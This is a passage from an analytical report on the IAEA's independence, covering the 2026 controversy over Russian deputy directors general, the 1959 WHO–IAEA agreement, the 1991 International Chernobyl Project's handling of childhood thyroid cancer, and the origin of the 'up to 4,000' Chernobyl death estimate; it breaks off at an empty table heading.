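### Two objections to the head of nuclear energy

In September 2026 the Agency suspended Mikhail Chudakov, the Russian deputy director general who had run the Department of Nuclear Energy since February 2015. He had earlier held senior posts at Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that builds and fuels reactors at home and abroad. Greenpeace had called for his suspension soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But Digges (2026) reported in *IAEA suspends senior Russian official*, written for the environmental organisation Bellona, that the Agency acted for largely unrelated reasons. It was investigating a book Chudakov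 had published under a pseudonym, which contained insulting remarks about women and sexual minorities.

On 16 November Grossi told the Board he intended to replace Chudakov with another Russian, Alexey Ferapontov. Ferapontov was deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, which regulates nuclear safety in Russia. Ukraine had imposed sanctions on him in February 2023 over Russia's efforts to legitimise its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the choice "categorically unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). The Director General can appoint senior staff on his own authority, and Grossi offered the Board only an informal briefing. A Russian diplomat in Vienna said on 21 November that Grossi had approved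 the appointment and that Ferapontov would arrive in early 2027.

Three days later Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse the decision, and a European Union spokesperson said the EU regretted it. Greenpeace had already written to Grossi, pointing out that Ferapontov visited the occupied plant in an official capacity in April 2024. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) describes these objections in detail. They added to the older complaint about Rosatom. Only the Rosatom complaint depends on the Agency's promotional role, though the two are easily confused because both concern Russians in the same job.

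Rosatom sells reactors to the kind of country that the Department of Nuclear Energy advises. For more than eleven years, Chudakov, a former Rosatom manager, led the officials who help governments decide whether to build a nuclear plant and how to prepare for it. He might have favoured Russian designs, or been too ready to think that a country should build a plant of any design. The same worry would arise about a former executive of an American, French or Korean supplier, and it would remain after the war. This concern is a reason to check the department's advice, but it does not prove that anyone slanted the advice, and an inquiry into a book about other matters could not settle the question. Chudakov did not run the department that writes the safety standards.

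Ferapontov's links to the vendor are weaker. He joined the regulator in 2003 after working as a senior manager at two Russian insurance companies, according to Kommersant's *Гросси ответил на критику после назначения россиянина на пост замглавы в МАГАТЭ* (2026). He has therefore spent two decades at the body that is supposed to supervise Rosatom's plants. A doubt remains, because the Russian state both owns Rosatom and employs its regulator. Alexander Nikitin, Bellona's nuclear expert, argues that the Kremlin uses Rosatom's foreign projects to gain economic and political influence.

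The objection about Ukraine is much stronger in his case. Rostekhnadzor has issued Russian operating licences for three of Zaporizhzhia's six reactors, although the plant belongs to Ukraine under international law. When Rostekhnadzor announced one of these licences in December 2025, the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2025) declared it "legally null and void". The Agency, which keeps its own monitors at the plant, would have a deputy director general from an authority that claims to regulate the plant. This concerns the Agency's independence from a powerful member state, so it would be just as troubling if the Agency had never promoted nuclear power.

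Grossi replied that he appoints individuals and that an appointment neither endorses a policy nor rewards a country. Ukraine, however, had objected to what Ferapontov's office had done as well as to his nationality. International civil servants have a duty to act independently of their governments, and a rule barring people because of their nationality would be hard to defend. Grossi also told the BBC, in remarks reported by Kommersant, that another Russian had held the post before without any public outcry. This was not quite true, since Greenpeace had campaigned against Chudakov. Grossi described Ferapontov as a well-known expert in nuclear safety and security, but a different department handles those subjects.

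Sybiha hinted that another motive was Grossi's campaign at the time to become UN Secretary-General, since Russia can veto candidates for that office in the Security Council. Nikitin also pointed to Russia's payments to the Agency and its influence in the United Nations. Neither produced evidence of a deal, and Grossi could have chosen a Russian simply because a Russian had held the post before. In the same note to the Board, he proposed an American to run the Department of Management.

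## Did the 1959 agreement give the IAEA a veto over the World Health Organization?

On 28 May 1959 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, approved an agreement with the IAEA. Most of its thirteen articles deal with routine matters such as attendance at each other's meetings, statistics and the transfer of staff. Critics of nuclear power believe a few clauses let the IAEA stop the WHO from investigating the harm radiation does. If they are right, the WHO is little use as an outside check on the IAEA, and a finding both endorse deserves no more trust than one by the IAEA alone.

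### What the disputed clauses require

The WHO's *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations* contains the full text of the 1959 agreement. The IAEA's Board approved the disputed wording in September 1958, according to the agency's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958).

In Article I.2 the WHO recognises that the Agency has "primary responsibility" for research on atomic energy and for its peaceful use throughout the world, "without prejudice" to the WHO's right to concern itself with international health work, including research, "in all its aspects". The record of an earlier United Nations committee meeting shows that the heads of the UN's specialised agencies had advised against giving one body primary responsibility for so wide a field. The International Labour Organisation (ILO) feared that the Agency would take over the protection of workers. The WHO accepted the phrase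 but, on paper at least, kept its right to study how radiation affects health.

Article I.3 has caused most of the argument. When either body plans a programme on a subject in which the other "has or may have a substantial interest", it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an American anti-nuclear group, took this to mean that the Agency must agree to any WHO programme on the health effects of nuclear energy. *Conflicting Mandates, Co-Opted Studies*, which NIRS wrote in 2000, called for that requirement to be removed.

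The clause makes agreement the aim of the talks, but it does not forbid either body from going ahead if the talks fail. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, had already drawn this distinction in 1931, when it advised in a dispute between Poland and Lithuania that a duty to negotiate is not a duty to reach agreement. Article I.3 also applies equally to both sides, so if it gave the Agency a veto over the WHO's radiation research, it would give the WHO a veto over the Agency's work on health.

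Article III has a broad exemption that lets either body withhold information if, in its own judgement, sharing it would break a confidence or "interfere with the orderly conduct of its operations". If a government had given the Agency radiation measurements in confidence, the Agency could refuse to share them, and a WHO study might suffer. But the article covers only what one body must give the other, so it does not let the Agency stop the WHO from publishing its own findings. The Agency's 1957 agreement with the United Nations also has an article on confidential information, so the idea was not devised for the WHO.

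Under Article XII, either side can ask for a revision. If they cannot agree on one, either may end the agreement on 31 December of any year by giving notice by 30 June. The WHO could therefore leave within eighteen months of talks failing, but it has never done so.

### Is the wording standard?

The Agency signed relationship agreements with UN bodies, including the ILO, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation. The WHO has its own relationship agreements, so the clauses can be compared directly.

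| WHO's partner | Year of approval | Duty to consult | Who has "primary responsibility" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 1948 | Consult regularly on matters of common interest | Neither |
| FAO | 1948 | Consult regularly on matters of common interest | Neither |
| UNESCO | 1948 | If in doubt about who is responsible for a planned activity, consult with a view to "mutual agreement" | The WHO, for encouraging research in health and medicine |
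| IAEA | 1959 | If the other body has or may have a substantial interest in a planned activity, consult with a view to "mutual agreement" | The Agency, for atomic energy research and use |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1989 | Consult regularly on matters of common interest | Neither |
| Office International des Épizooties (animal health) | 2004 | Exchange draft programmes and take the other's recommendations into account | Neither |

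The wording is not unique to the 1959 agreement, but it is not standard either. The phrase about mutual agreement comes almost word for word from the WHO's agreement with UNESCO, which was not written with reactors in mind. However, UNESCO has to consult the WHO in this way only when it is unclear which of them should do the work. The IAEA and the WHO have to consult whenever their interests overlap, as they always would in a study of illness near a reactor.

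The UNESCO agreement also puts the WHO in the stronger position, because UNESCO recognises the WHO's primary responsibility. If such clauses amounted to a veto, the WHO would have had one over some of UNESCO's work since 1948. By contrast, the WHO's 1999 agreement with the Universal Postal Union, on sending infectious samples by post, explicitly makes each joint project "subject to the approval" of both parties.

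### The case for a veto in practice

The critics' best argument is that, whatever the agreement's wording, the Agency could use negotiations to stall WHO work until the WHO gave up. Suppose the WHO wants to survey illness around a damaged reactor and the Agency would prefer that it did not. The Agency could delay the survey by asking for changes and more meetings. The WHO would lose time and perhaps the cooperation of governments that value the Agency's help. After a few such experiences, WHO officials might stop proposing surveys, and there would be no record of a refusal. Oliver Tickell, an environmental writer, made this charge in The Guardian (2009), calling the result an "effective veto". He conceded that the language looks even-handed but argued that its effect had been one-sided.

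The campaign against the agreement grew out of Chernobyl. *The Crime of Chernobyl* (Tchertkoff, 2020) draws on years of filming in contaminated villages for Swiss television. According to its preface, the first French edition, published in 2006, inspired IndependentWHO, a coalition of anti-nuclear and medical groups. From April 2007, one to three of the coalition's members stood outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every working day to demand a revision of the agreement. They called the protest the Hippocratic Vigil.

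IndependentWHO accused the WHO of waiting five years before it visited the contaminated areas, according to Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy*. That overlooks a WHO mission to the Soviet Union in 1989, although even that came three years after the accident. In Inter Press Service's *Fukushima, Chernobyl Raise Questions about WHO's Role* (2011), Jean Ziegler, a Swiss academic who was then vice-president of the UN Human Rights Council's advisory committee, said the WHO's position was that the IAEA alone is responsible for the victims of a nuclear accident. Tchertkoff told the same reporter that the WHO had only five people working on radiation, two of them graduates with no experience. The WHO did not respond to the news agency's request for an interview.

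Ziegler's account is hard to reconcile with the WHO's other commitments. The International Health Regulations of 2005, a treaty the WHO administers, give it its own legal basis for verifying and monitoring radiation emergencies and helping affected countries, according to a 2011 WHO presentation. The WHO also conducted its own assessment of the health risks from Fukushima, which an official of its radiation programme described to an Agency meeting (van Deventer, *WHO's response to the Fukushima Daiichi NPP accident*). The complaint about staff is more credible, although it comes from an opponent and the WHO never confirmed the number.

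Campaigners also argue that the Agency outranks the WHO because it reports to the UN Security Council, while the WHO reports to the less powerful Economic and Social Council. The Agency can report directly to the Security Council, chiefly on threats to peace such as a state's diversion of nuclear material. This gives it prestige, but no authority to give orders to the WHO.

### The missing proceedings

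The most specific accusation concerns a conference on the health effects of Chernobyl and other radiation accidents, which the WHO held in Geneva from 20 to 23 November 1995. About 700 people attended. According to *Appeal by health professionals for independence of the World Health Organization* (Baum, Beretta-Piccoli, Bertell and colleagues, 2007), the WHO promised to publish the proceedings by March 1996, but the participants were still waiting more than eleven years later. Tickell adds that the full proceedings of a second conference, in Kyiv in 2001, never appeared either. He acknowledges that a senior WHO spokesman had claimed otherwise in Le Monde diplomatique. The disagreement may be over the word "full", since organisers often publish only a selection of papers.

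Baum and colleagues blame the confidentiality clause. Their main evidence is a remark by Hiroshi Nakajima, the WHO's Director-General in 1995. They report that he told Swiss Italian television in 2001 that the proceedings had been censored because of the legal relationship between the WHO and the IAEA. The remark deserves serious attention because Nakajima was in a position to know, but this is an opponent's summary of what he said on television six years after the event, and the campaigners cite no letter or minutes to support it.

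The confidentiality clause, Article III, is a poor explanation because it only lets each body withhold confidential information, and speakers in Geneva had already presented their papers to hundreds of people. If Nakajima was right about the Agency's influence, it probably worked through a private objection or the WHO's own caution, not through Article III.

The deadline for the Geneva proceedings fell just before the IAEA's own Chernobyl conference in Vienna in April 1996. This timing could raise suspicion, because the Vienna conference was more likely to become the standard account if the Geneva papers were not in print. However, *One Decade After*, the IAEA's proceedings of the Vienna conference, states that the meeting took "particular account" of the findings from Geneva. Nakajima also gave an opening address in Vienna, according to an IAEA report on the meeting. These facts don't prove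 that the Vienna conference treated the Geneva findings fairly, but they show that the Agency acknowledged the Geneva conference.

On 4 May 2011 Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, met representatives of IndependentWHO. The Independent's *UN health agency upholds research on nuclear radiation* reported that she promised to find out why the proceedings of the 2001 conference had not appeared. Ten years after the conference, she apparently could not give the reason. Disorganization or a shortage of money could explain both failures just as well as censorship could, and the evidence does not settle which it was.

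### Veto, deference or neglect?

The WHO has consistently rejected the critics' reading. In a February 2001 statement, quoted in a critical article by the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, a German left-wing organization, it denied any "submission of one organization to the authority of the other". It repeated the point after Chan's meeting with the campaigners. The denial is correct about the agreement's text, but it does not address the charge that the WHO gives way in practice.

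To document a veto, critics would need a case in which the WHO proposed something, the Agency objected and the WHO backed down. None of the cases they cite has all three elements. The closest may be the case of Keith Baverstock, a British radiation scientist who worked for the WHO's European office from 1991 to 2003. He warned his managers that new evidence from nuclear-test veterans and from soldiers exposed to depleted uranium showed that the usual models understated the risk from radiation. Tickell writes that the WHO sacked him, while the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation says that censorship and vilification drove him to leave. In both accounts the pressure came from inside the WHO, and neither describes the Agency intervening. Baverstock published his paper in a peer-reviewed journal in 2005.

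The early years of the agreement also suggest that the IAEA had no veto. In 1963 Marcolino Candau, head of the WHO, wrote to Sigvard Eklund, his counterpart at the IAEA, that an atomic energy agency was the wrong body to recommend acceptable radiation doses for the public. Each side complained that the other was planning meetings without consulting it, and IAEA staff feared losing almost $1.4 million in aid funds to the WHO. Candau evidently did not think the agreement required him to keep quiet, although the IAEA later became the leading body for radiation standards.

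Deference explains more than the agreement's text does, because an official who thinks radiation is the Agency's subject will leave it to the Agency, whatever Article I.3 requires. This habit may predate the agreement. Tchertkoff contrasts a 1956 WHO study group, whose geneticists warned that the growing atomic industry threatened future generations, with a 1958 group, which hoped for a generation that had learned to "accommodate ignorance and uncertainty". The second group reported before the agreement took effect, so the agreement cannot have dictated its conclusions. Tchertkoff presents the change as a step towards the WHO's submission in 1959, but the two groups had different subjects, genetics and mental health. Shared experts are a more likely source of influence. Lowry Dobson, who was in charge of the WHO's radiation work from 1958, had ties to the US Atomic Energy Commission.

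Low funding would have had much the same effect. A staff of five could not have run large cancer studies across three countries, even with the Agency's encouragement. Deference and low funding also reinforce each other, because governments that regard radiation as the Agency's business have little reason to pay the WHO to study it.

The WHO was also divided. Tchertkoff told Inter Press Service that some of its officials thought worsening events might force it to reconsider its policy on radiation, while others feared that this would amount to admitting decades of inaction. Outsiders sometimes mistook ordinary statements for a change of course. The linear no-threshold model that regulators usually use already implies that no low level of radiation is harmless, but when Chan told the campaigners this, Zumach (2011) reported it in *Radioaktive Strahlung immer gefährlich* as a first admission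 and a break with the Agency.

The member states bear much of the responsibility. They could have asked to revise the agreement at any Assembly since 1959, but Tickell admits that IndependentWHO struggled to win their support. Many of the governments that vote in the Assembly also sit on the Agency's Board, and those with large nuclear industries may be content with a WHO that does little about radiation. This would make the WHO a weaker check on the Agency even without the agreement. When the two bodies reach the same conclusion about an accident, as they did in a 2005 joint press release on Chernobyl, readers need to know whether the WHO did its own analysis.

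### The 2026 resolution

On 23 May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA79.13, the first in which the WHO's members agreed on a comprehensive approach to radiation. The resolution covers ionising radiation, such as X-rays and fallout, and non-ionising radiation, such as ultraviolet light. The World Health Assembly's *Radiation and health* (2026) affirms the WHO's "principal role in providing guidance on radiation and health". It also asks the WHO's Director-General to map which organisations work on the subject, what their mandates are and where there are gaps, "highlighting in particular WHO's mandate". The results are due at the 2028 Assembly.

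The phrase "principal role" does not conflict with the Agency's "primary responsibility", though it sounds like a reply to it. The first concerns guidance on health, and the second concerns the development of atomic energy. The new phrase is also in the preamble, where it creates no duty, and the same sentence commits the WHO to collaborate with the Agency and several other bodies. The WHO says in its own summary that the resolution "reaffirms" its leadership, which implies that its members gave it no new power.

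The resolution does not mention the 1959 agreement. The Assembly could not have revised that agreement without the Agency's consent, and it did not ask for a revision. The duty to consult, the confidentiality clause and the Agency's primary responsibility remain in force. The Assembly instead asked the WHO to continue working with the Agency. Much of that cooperation is medical. In a statement to the Assembly, the IAEA (2023) listed nutrition, diseases spread by insects, and radiation safety for patients and health workers. Those projects give the WHO a reason to be careful about withdrawing from the agreement.

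The resolution will matter most if it leads to independent research, which requires staff. By mid-2026 the WHO was due to have shed 2,371 people, about a quarter of its December 2024 workforce, according to Health Policy Watch. The mapping could still help critics of the agreement, because it gives governments an official opportunity to ask whether Article I.3 is an obstacle. If they sought a revision at the Assembly in May 2028 and the Agency refused, the WHO would have only until 30 June to give notice to end the agreement that year. If it missed that date, the agreement would last until at least the end of 2029.

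## Did the 1991 International Chernobyl Project understate the harm?

In June 1989, three years after the Chernobyl explosion, the WHO sent a small team of experts to the Soviet Union. Some Soviet scientists were blaming radiation for many kinds of illness in the contaminated regions. The team concluded that these illnesses were "much more likely to be due to psychological factors and stress", and that blaming radiation added to the stress. The WHO has no duty to promote nuclear power, so its conclusion is a useful comparison for the one an IAEA project reached two years later.

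That October, the Soviet government asked the IAEA for a larger study. The government wanted foreign experts to assess the measures it had already taken and its plan to move people out of any place where a child born in 1986 would receive more than 350 mSv over a lifetime. Many people in the affected republics of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, including scientists, thought this limit was too high.

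### The study and its findings

The IAEA ran the International Chernobyl Project with six other organisations, including the WHO and UNSCEAR. A committee of scientists directed the work and took responsibility for the conclusions. Its chairman, Itsuzo Shigematsu, headed the institute in Hiroshima that studies survivors of the atomic bombs, and its vice-chairman was an IAEA official. The IAEA's summary brochure, *The International Chernobyl Project*, lists the committee as having 19 members, but the longer overview of the same title (1991) names 21.

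About 200 volunteer experts made some 50 trips to the Soviet Union. They gave residents 8,000 dosimeters, badges that record radiation from outside the body, to carry for two months. Nine out of ten badges registered less than 0.2 mSv, the smallest dose they could detect. Doctors also examined 1,356 people in seven contaminated settlements and, for comparison, six with little contamination. That is about 104 people per settlement, so the brochure's figure of "as many as 250" in each makes this part of the project sound bigger than it was.

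The project covered only the 825,000 or so people still living on contaminated land, leaving out the liquidators and most evacuees. Fred Mettler, the American doctor who led the health studies, later explained in the IAEA's *Bulletin* that nobody could reduce the doses the emergency workers had already received, whereas residents still faced decisions about moving. This scope was sensible for advising on relocation but poor for measuring the accident's harm, because it excluded many of the people with the highest doses.

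The committee found "no health disorders that could be attributed directly to radiation exposure". Many adults were ill in both the contaminated and the clean settlements. Anxiety was widespread, and 72 per cent of adults in the contaminated settlements wanted to leave. The committee said Soviet records were not detailed enough to rule out a rise in some kinds of tumour. It also said there might be a detectable increase in thyroid tumours in the future, based on the thyroid doses that Soviet officials reported for children. It expected any overall rise in cancer to be hard to detect, even with large studies.

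The committee thought the authorities' relocation policy went further than radiation protection required. It estimated that residents of the contaminated settlements it surveyed would receive 80 to 160 mSv over 70 years, compared with official estimates of 150 to 400 mSv. Moving them would typically spare them no more radiation than they would get from natural sources. The Soviet measures cost the equivalent of $200,000 to $700,000 per person-sievert avoided, while western European planners used values of $10,000 to $20,000. The committee still advised against relaxing the policy because people were already very anxious.

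A Ukrainian official objected that this reasoning ignored lost farmland, lost jobs and the danger from the wrecked reactor. The project's experts replied that they had left social questions to the government. The later dispute about thyroid cancer does not affect the advice on relocation. The cancers came from iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that loses half its activity every eight days. The iodine had decayed long before 1990, so moving a child that year could not have reduced the dose to the thyroid.

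### What the examinations could have detected

Thyroid cancer normally affects about one child in a million each year. The doctors examined nearly 800 children, and a group that size would normally produce about one case every 1,250 years. If the accident had multiplied the rate by a hundred, the group would still have produced only about one case every 12.5 years. Even at that higher rate, the doctors would have needed about 30,000 children for a 95 per cent chance of at least one new case in a year.

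The rise was close to a hundredfold in the worst-hit region, Gomel in southern Belarus. The thyroid cancer rate there in 1990–94 was 92 cases per million children a year, according to a 1996 review in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. But the doctors were less likely to find a case than the calculation suggests, because roughly half the children lived in the clean settlements. The doctors also chose children aged two, five or ten, and the two-year-olds had been born after the iodine was gone.

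Ultrasound can reveal tumours years before they cause symptoms. Even if the scans had found ten years' worth of tumours at once, at the hundredfold rate, the expected number among all 800 children would have been 0.8. The examinations could show whether the children were growing normally or were short of red blood cells, but evidence on whether thyroid cancer was increasing had to come from hospitals and cancer registries.

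### "Hearsay"

The committee wrote about leukaemia and thyroid tumours in its overview: "Only hearsay information relating to such tumours was available." When the project's scientists presented their results in Vienna in May 1991, the head of the Belarusian government's Chernobyl committee asked them to change that sentence. He said doctors had registered 14 thyroid cancers in the Gomel region in 1990, compared with a single case in the years up to 1985. Specialists in Minsk had checked the diagnoses and Moscow had confirmed them. The IAEA's proceedings of the conference (1991) record the exchange.

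He was speaking about children, for whom 14 cases is a very high number. At one case per million children a year, 14 cases would be expected among 14 million children, and Belarus had only about 10 million people of all ages.

Mykola Tronko, who directed the Institute of Endocrinology in Kyiv, then reported that his clinic had operated on 20 thyroid cancers in 1990, up from one or two in earlier years. Tronko accepted that better medical care might explain the jump, because experience in Japan suggested radiation took about ten years to cause such tumours. But he thought other pollution and a shortage of iodine in the local diet might have shortened the delay, and he warned against assuming that the first radiation-induced cancers were still years away.

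Mettler's reply is the most important evidence in the dispute. He told the conference that since the project ended, pathologists at his own institute had confirmed 20 cases of thyroid cancer at his request. He did not say which hospital the cases came from. He added that he might not know for another five or ten years whether radiation was the cause, because doctors had begun to use ultrasound and nobody knew the normal rate of the disease well.

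The best-known criticism of the project comes from *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006). Keith Baverstock is the radiation scientist who, according to campaigners, left the WHO because of censorship, and Dillwyn Williams is a specialist in thyroid cancer. They write that doctors in Belarus and Ukraine reported cases to the team in 1990, and that these "were apparently not followed up". This is slightly unfair to Mettler, the project's health leader, who did have 20 cases checked, though too late to influence the committee's conclusions. He had confirmed tumours by the time of the conference, so "hearsay" was no longer an accurate word for them.

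One committee member, Viktor Baryakhtar, vice-president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, publicly protested against the statement that neither the project nor any competent local study had substantiated the reported health effects. He called it too optimistic and, in its present form, "unacceptable". His own evidence was mixed. Some of it concerned immune problems and complications of pregnancy, which are hard to link to radiation, and he admitted that much of it had been unchecked while the committee was working.

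The historian Kate Brown makes a much broader accusation in *Manual for Survival* (2019), for which she searched Soviet archives. She argues that local doctors recorded a wide rise in illness, including childhood thyroid cancer, and that the IAEA and other international bodies helped to hide it. The environmental scientist Jim Smith replied in a review for the *Journal of Radiological Protection* that she had chosen her evidence selectively and left out much of the published research.

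Smith's objection is stronger against Brown's wider claims than against her account of the thyroid cancers. Soviet health records could be very unreliable. In Vienna, Mettler showed Belarusian tables in which adult influenza in contaminated districts fell from 200–300 cases per 10,000 people in 1986 to 9 in 1987, then rose to 500–600 in 1988. Disease alone could not explain those swings, so they must largely reflect how doctors reported it. Such records cannot establish that radiation made a population sicker. A thyroid cancer diagnosis is easier to verify because the surgeon keeps the tissue and a pathologist in another country can examine it.

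Mettler defended the project in 1996 by arguing that it had predicted the cancers. The full technical report forecast that in a hypothetical settlement of 10,000 people, each receiving 0.1 Sv from outside the body over 70 years, thyroid cancers would almost double, with most of the extra cases in children. It also recommended special medical care for children with high thyroid doses. These passages are hard to reconcile with the idea that the project set out to hide the risk.

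The forecast was right about the disease and who would get it, but it placed the cancers in "the decades to come" when surgeons were already removing them. The Soviet dose figures gave good reason to investigate further. The overview gives average thyroid doses for young children ranging from less than 0.2 gray to 3.2 gray, depending on the settlement. The gray measures the energy radiation deposits in tissue, and for iodine-131 a thyroid dose of one gray equals one sievert. Some children's thyroids had therefore received, within weeks, many times the dose that the rest of the body would receive in a lifetime. The project did understate the harm from thyroid cancer, and some of the evidence against its wording was available before the conference ended.

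### How the doubts gave way

The Belarusian registry had averaged about one childhood case a year in the decade before the accident, but it recorded 27 in 1990 and 55 in 1991. In 1992 two letters to the journal *Nature* brought the increase to Western scientists' attention. Three Belarusian doctors, Kazakov, Demidchik and Astakhova, wrote one, and Baverstock, Williams and three colleagues wrote the other.

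Many scientists were sceptical, on reasonable grounds. Doctors had given iodine-131 to many patients for decades, and Swedish studies of those patients had found no significant risk of thyroid cancer. The cancers had also appeared only four years after the accident, whereas the first case among Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout from an American weapons test took eight years to appear. And when doctors begin examining children's necks with ultrasound, they find tumours that they would once have missed.

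The Swedish evidence was incomplete because almost none of the patients were children, and X-ray studies showed that the risk to the thyroid is greatest in those exposed youngest. A European Commission panel examined the Belarusian cases as they stood in November 1992, according to CORDIS's *Report on thyroid cancer in Chernobyl children*. *Thyroid cancer in children in Belarus after Chernobyl* (1993), an article in the WHO's statistical quarterly, found the reported increases consistent with radioactive iodine as the cause.

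Regional differences also counted against the idea that doctors were finding more cases merely because they were looking harder. Gomel had 92 cases per million children a year, compared with 14.6 in the rest of Belarus. By 1996 the IAEA's own *Bulletin* had published the view that radioactive iodine was "highly likely" to be responsible and that there was no other plausible explanation.

A later Ukrainian study addressed the screening problem. Between 1998 and 2000, doctors examined 13,127 people who had been under 18 and living in the most contaminated area at the time of the accident. Dialogue Earth's *Higher thyroid cancer rate from Chernobyl confirmed* reported that they found 45 thyroid cancers, where 11.2 would have been expected without radiation. The risk also rose with the dose of radioactive iodine, which extra screening could not easily explain because the doctors screened everyone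 in the study. Baverstock and Williams regard the question as settled by 2005, when another study compared the doses of people with and without the disease.

In *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (UNSCEAR, 2017), released in April 2018, UNSCEAR counted about 20,000 thyroid cancer cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 and living in the affected areas in 1986. According to UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site*, UNSCEAR judged that radiation had probably caused a quarter of them, which is about 5,000 cases.

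The other three-quarters show why the early sceptics' doubts were reasonable. UNSCEAR's previous count, for 1991 to 2005, was 7,000. The Australian Associated Press reported that the number had nearly tripled partly because the group was getting older, which raises anyone's risk, and partly because doctors had become better at finding the disease. The share due to radiation was much higher among the first cases. Baverstock and Williams note that almost every thyroid cancer in a child in parts of Belarus in the mid-1990s was due to the accident.

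Few of these patients have died, because thyroid cancer usually responds well to treatment. But the preferred treatment is to remove the whole thyroid and then destroy any remaining cancer with a large dose of iodine-131. Baverstock and Williams argue that the slow acceptance of the increase delayed foreign help to the countries treating these children.

### What the IAEA's mandate explains

The scientific opinion of the time is enough to explain much of the project's reassurance. Most radiation specialists doubted that iodine-131 could cause so many cancers so soon, and the WHO team had been just as reassuring in 1989. A Red Cross mission in early 1990 also attributed many of the reported illnesses to stress, better screening and changes in diet. Even if the IAEA had never promoted nuclear power, its experts would probably have told residents that radiation had not caused most of their illnesses,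 and they would probably have been right.

The WHO comparison is less helpful on thyroid cancer. The WHO team visited in 1989, before the surge in cases, so it never had to decide how to interpret them, as the project did. Officials from the WHO and UNSCEAR sat on the project's committee, which agreed the wording of its conclusions, so two bodies that had no task of promoting nuclear energy shared responsibility for the word "hearsay". This is evidence against blaming the IAEA's mandate alone, although the IAEA provided the project's secretariat and may have had more influence over the text than its one seat on the committee suggests.

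The Soviet government wanted reassuring findings, which also suited the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear energy. The head of the Soviet delegation told the conference that one of the project's ultimate goals was "instilling confidence in the affected populations". Officials from Belarus and Ukraine wanted the experts to acknowledge more harm, but Moscow had requested the project. The team would have written much the same conclusions whether it was trying to please its host or to protect the nuclear industry, so the conclusions cannot show which pressure mattered more.

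Events after 1992 fit the promotional explanation better. Baverstock, then at the WHO's European office, was publicising the cancers. He and Williams recall that senior IAEA officials were "antagonistic" to reports that radiation had caused them. They think the IAEA's mandate and its close links with the industry made such evidence unwelcome. But Baverstock and Williams were on one side of the dispute, and they give no examples of what the officials said or did. They also describe the WHO as divided and badly coordinated, so it is a poor guide to how an independent body would have behaved.

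The difference in outlook showed briefly in an exchange at the Vienna conference. Abel González, an IAEA official, asked whether any study could ever detect late effects of the accident. He reasoned that doses were about a hundred times lower than in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a study would need 10,000 times as many people. His rule was correct, since the necessary sample grows with the square of the reduction in dose, but he was applying it to whole-body doses. Mettler, the outside scientist, answered that thyroid cancers might be "very easy to see" in some groups of children. He was more open to bad news than González, though this was only one exchange, and González said he was not arguing against further studies.

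The IAEA's brochure for the public is also milder than the overview. The overview says that the data cannot exclude an increase in some tumours, which the brochure changes to a "slight" increase, although nothing in the overview limits its size. The overview gives average thyroid doses of up to 3.2 gray, while the brochure's section on doses says only that the averages "varied widely". These changes make the danger to children look smaller, as one would expect if the IAEA's interest in nuclear power had influenced the wording. But the brochure also softens the criticism of Soviet policy, by saying that relocation "could" have been less extensive where the overview says it "should" have been. An editor who wanted a calm, simple text for worried readers might have made all these changes without considering the nuclear industry.

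## Where did the figure of "up to 4,000" Chernobyl deaths come from?

By 2005 scientists agreed that Chernobyl had caused thousands of thyroid cancers, few of them fatal, and the debate was now about deaths from all cancers. On 5 September the IAEA, the WHO and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) issued a joint press release, *Chernobyl: the true scale of the accident* (2005). It began by announcing that "a total of up to 4000 people" could eventually die of radiation from the accident. Seven scientists had calculated this figure nine years earlier, and it covered only about 600,000 people. Some journalists took it as the toll for the whole world, as RFE/RL's *Chornobyl 20 Years After* (2006) did.

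### The Forum and its three texts

The release announced the findings of the Chernobyl Forum, which the IAEA had set up in 2003. Seven other international bodies (the WHO, UNSCEAR, UNDP, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN's environment and humanitarian offices, and the World Bank) took part, as did the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The IAEA said the Forum's mission was to produce "authoritative consensual statements" about the accident's effects. The IAEA convened the experts on the environment, and UNDP dealt with the economy. The WHO convened the experts on health and was therefore in charge of the health findings, although the Forum's scientific secretary, Mikhail Balonov, worked for the IAEA.

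In 2002 the United Nations proposed a research board on which dissenting scientists could argue their case alongside the established bodies. Baverstock and Williams regret that the IAEA's initiative instead produced the Forum, which had a narrower membership.

The Chernobyl Forum's experts wrote about 600 pages in three volumes, including the WHO group's report on health. The Forum's digest, *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), summarised them in about fifty pages for governments and the public, and the press release summarised the digest. These summaries left out a lot, and Baverstock and Williams point out that the headline figure was less than half the number of deaths a reader could derive from the full health report.

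The release also described the estimates as "new numbers" from a team of more than 100 scientists. Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation* traced the 4,000 to a 1996 paper with seven authors. The lead author, Elisabeth Cardis of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO, told the magazine that she and her colleagues had never meant the paper to make headlines ten years later.

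### The 1996 projection

Cardis and her colleagues wrote the paper for the Vienna conference of April 1996, and the IAEA published it in the proceedings, *One Decade After Chernobyl* (1996). They projected deaths rather than counting them. They divided the exposed people into four groups, estimated each group's average dose, and applied the cancer risks found among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, calculating the risk up to age 95.

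The table shows their results. The "strict control zones" were the most contaminated areas where people still lived. The collective doses are calculated from the two columns before them.

| Group | People | Average dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Extra deaths from solid cancers | Extra deaths from leukaemia | All extra deaths | Cancer deaths expected anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
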